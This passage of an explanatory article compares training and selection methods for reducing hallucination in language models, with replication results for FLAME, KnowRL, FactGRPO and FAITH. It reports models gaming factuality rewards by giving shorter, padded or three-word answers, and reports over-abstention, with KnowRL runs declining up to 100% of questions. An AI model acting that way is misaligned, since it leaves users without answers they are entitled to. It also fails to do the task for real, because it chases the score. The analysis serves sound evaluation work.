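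A pilot study with a smaller Llama model explains that change. Access to retrieved documents raised the model's precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. But when the researchers trained the model to prefer the answers written with documents over its own, its precision without documents fell to 23.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to facts in the preferred answers that the model did not know, so training encouraged it to make unfamiliar claims. Ranking the model's own answers by precision and training it on those rankings raised the figure to 41.6%. A service that only selects among answers avoids this risk, because the base model does not learn from the labels.

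F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, keeps one set of pairs but adds a label to each answer for whether it is factual. Besides swapping the pairs in which judges preferred the false answer, it changes the DPO loss to

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where *m* measures how much training has shifted the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Δ*h* is 1 if the chosen answer is true and the rejected one false, and 0 otherwise. A larger *λ* means that the model must favor the true answer more strongly before the loss becomes small.

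The researchers tested F-DPO on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 5 out of 10 for factuality. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO lowered it below the model's original rate in six, with the largest drop in Qwen3 8B, from 42.4% to 8.4%. In the seventh, Gemma 2 2B, the rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%.

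Swapping labels helped some models much more than others. In Qwen2.5 14B, the rate was 8.0% with standard DPO, 3.6% with swapping alone and 0.8% with the full method. In Qwen3 8B, swapping alone lowered it only from 30.2% to 28.0%.

GPT-4o-mini also supplied the factuality labels for training, so the models may have learned to produce answers that it rates as factual. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions are scored without it. On these, Qwen2.5 14B's score rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, whereas standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

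If a doctor marks answer C as false, every label that ranked C above A is switched to rank A above C. This swap changes only the data, so the corrected labels can also be used to train a reward model for selecting among outputs.

### Checking claims against search results

A system can also look for evidence after the base model has answered. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses language models and Google Search to research a finished answer and revise it. For answer C, such a system could search for whether antibiotics cure colds, find in a guideline that they do not, and correct the claim.

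The same check can help select an answer. The system splits each candidate into claims, searches for evidence, and removes any candidate with a false medical claim. The preference reward model then chooses among the rest. Checking 20 claims in each of 16 candidates would take 320 searches for one question. To save time, the system can check the highest-scoring candidate first and check the next only if the first fails. Developers can also use such checks in training. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) turn verdicts on individual claims into rewards for individual tokens.

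The results depend heavily on where the system looks for evidence. Amatya and colleagues checked claims from biographies first against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision fell by about 20 points, because the passages found there supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported. Their automatic checker treats a claim without evidence the same as a false one.

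Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims the checker accepted but only 65% of its rejections. An editor that deleted every rejected claim would remove a good deal of accurate information. The health service should treat a rejection as a reason to search again or ask a person.

### Finding one error in a long answer

Checking claims one by one would be unnecessary if a reward model could spot an error in the full text. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability using answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Each answer had two versions, one with false statements inserted and the other with similar but true statements in the same places, at about one insertion per 1,000 tokens. The reward model passed if it favored the true version.

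GPT-4o detected errors fairly well in answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally got worse as length increased. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at either end. A Skywork reward model that outputs a single number was less affected by length, but it detected errors more reliably near the end than elsewhere. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. A developer can repeat the test by planting a wrong dose at different points in the service's own answers.

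Giving the reward model sources does not fully solve the problem. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge whether the sources support each sentence, and then to reason about whether the sentence is true. These two judgments can differ. For example, if a source says that *1984* was published in 1949, a careless reader may conclude that Orwell wrote it that year, but he finished it in 1948.

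The questions came from a commercial search engine, and about 87% of the answers were correct. The reward model's F1 score for finding incorrect sentences was 0.34, or 0.345 with reinforcement learning. A model trained on labels for each sentence, but without the separate check against sources, scored 0.32. The check therefore helped a little, but even the best version missed many errors or raised many false alarms.

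### Rewards that make answers thinner

A reward given only when every claim in an answer is supported encourages a model to say less, because shorter answers score better even if their sentences are no more accurate. Suppose each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. An answer of 16 sentences then has a 44% chance of containing no unsupported sentence, and an answer of eight has a 66% chance.

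Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured this effect in two small models. They wrote a checklist of the information that a good answer to each question should contain, and trained the models with different rewards. Their mixed reward was

$$0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,W$$

where *G* is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, *C* measures coverage of the checklist, and *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. These are the results for Qwen3 4B:

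| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Mixed | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Training for support alone had an even stronger effect on the other model, a version of Llama 8B. The share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 51.2%, while coverage fell from 36.4% to 16.3% and the number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.6. In early runs, the model's answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

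The mixed reward improved both support and coverage in both models, because an answer no longer lost all its credit for one unsupported sentence. But similar automatic judges and checklists produced both the training rewards and the test scores, so people judging the answers might see a smaller improvement.

Best-of-*N* with a reward that measures only support would have the same bias and tend to return the shortest candidate. On a medical question, that candidate might leave out when to see a doctor. The health service can prevent this by listing the points each kind of answer must include.

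### Scoring abstention above a wrong answer

If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, guessing never does worse than declining. To change this, a developer can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*k* for a wrong answer. If the answer is right with probability *p*, its expected score is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). Answering is then better than declining only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

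With *k* = 1, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With *k* = 9, which might suit questions about drug doses, the threshold rises to 90%.

Raters often rank abstention too low because they penalize refusals more than factual errors. The labeling instructions should therefore have them rank an honest "I don't know" above a wrong answer but below a right one. The system can also add an abstention to every pool of candidates so that there is always one to select.

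Menick and colleagues used their reward model to decide when GopherCite should decline to answer. When it declined the third of questions whose answers scored lowest, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90% on factual questions and from 67% to 80% on questions that needed an explanation. For every 100 factual questions, that means about 60 good answers and 7 bad ones, compared with 80 and 20 when it answered everything. Losing 20 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad answer is more than about 1.5 times the benefit of a good one.

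Training can make a model decline too many questions. The training method KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so declining has the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below two thirds. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training, models in four runs ended up declining 97% to 100% of questions. These runs either left out the initial supervised stage or used the faster learning rate in the published code. With the supervised stage and the slower rate given in the original paper, refusals during training stayed at about 0.2%.

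The released KnowRL model shows how abstention can distort a score. Its accuracy on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, counting only the questions it answered. But it declined 93.0% of the questions, up from 10.2%, and its number of right answers fell from nine to two.

### Five methods under the same test

Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods of training for factuality, including FLAME and KnowRL. They first repeated each experiment as closely as they could, and none of the five reproduced completely:

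| Method | What the training rewards | Result when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Helpfulness and factual precision, ranked separately | Precision 2.6 points above standard DPO (published: 5.6) |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences with well-supported claims | Released model gained 2.7 points, retrained model lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Right answers, and declining over being wrong | Score rose as published, but through abstention |
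| FactGRPO | Supported claims, plus a small bonus for relevance | Precision on biographies rose 1.1 points (published: 21.2) |
| FAITH | Right answers, and declining when the model seems not to know | Precision rose 0.3 points (published: 1.2), with almost no abstentions |

When replicated, FLAME still improved accuracy, but by less than published. The replication did not support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness, because its win rate against standard DPO was 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%. Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models and the original judge was no longer available, so the replication used substitutes, which may explain part of the gap.

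The team then trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with each method and gave all versions the same tests:

| Version | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, declined | TruthfulQA, right | Precision on biographies | True claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
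| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall. FactGRPO answered slightly more SimpleQA questions correctly, but it also got about 53% of all questions wrong, compared with 15% for the untrained model, because it declined to answer far less often.

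Once irrelevant claims no longer earned credit, two results on biographies were significantly better than the untrained model's. FAITH had higher precision, but only because its biographies were about three words long. FactGRPO's F1 score was 0.017 higher with *K* set to 20 claims, but the difference was no longer significant with *K* set to 23.

The rewards help explain these results because they mostly favored format, length or brevity over accuracy. FactGRPO's main reward is *S*/(1 + *T*), which rises with the number of claims even when precision stays the same. Adding the history of penicillin to the cold answer would raise the reward from 0.40 to 0.67. FAITH learned from very short reference answers and then gave short answers to every kind of prompt. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers above those of the FLAME-trained model.

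Measurement also made the results less certain. When the team ran the automatic claim checker twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Removing credit for irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. These drops were larger than most of the differences between the methods.

The comparison covers only one small model, with one training run per method. The researchers trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole model, and generally trained for less time than each method's developers did. FactGRPO, for instance, received about a tenth of its published training. Larger models or full training might give better results.

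All five methods change the language model's weights, so the study did not test selection. But a reward that scores padded answers higher would also lead best-of-*N* to return them. Before using a factuality reward for selection, a developer should check how it scores true but irrelevant claims, one-word answers and abstentions.

### How often a model guesses

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates

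$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{abstentions}}$$

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. By the same formula, the Llama model in Amatya and colleagues' SimpleQA results had a guessing rate of 16% before FactGRPO training and 56% after it.

These rates describe how models behave when they lack the right answer, not how often they are right. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses on 10% of the rest. Both give six wrong answers, but the first is far more useful because it answers 50 more questions correctly.

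Comparing how often different companies' models guess can't show the effect of preference feedback, because the companies also use different training data and methods, which influence guessing too. Isolating the effect would require testing the same model before and after training on preference feedback. A service that leaves the model's weights fixed can instead compare the guessing rate of single answers with that of answers selected using feedback.
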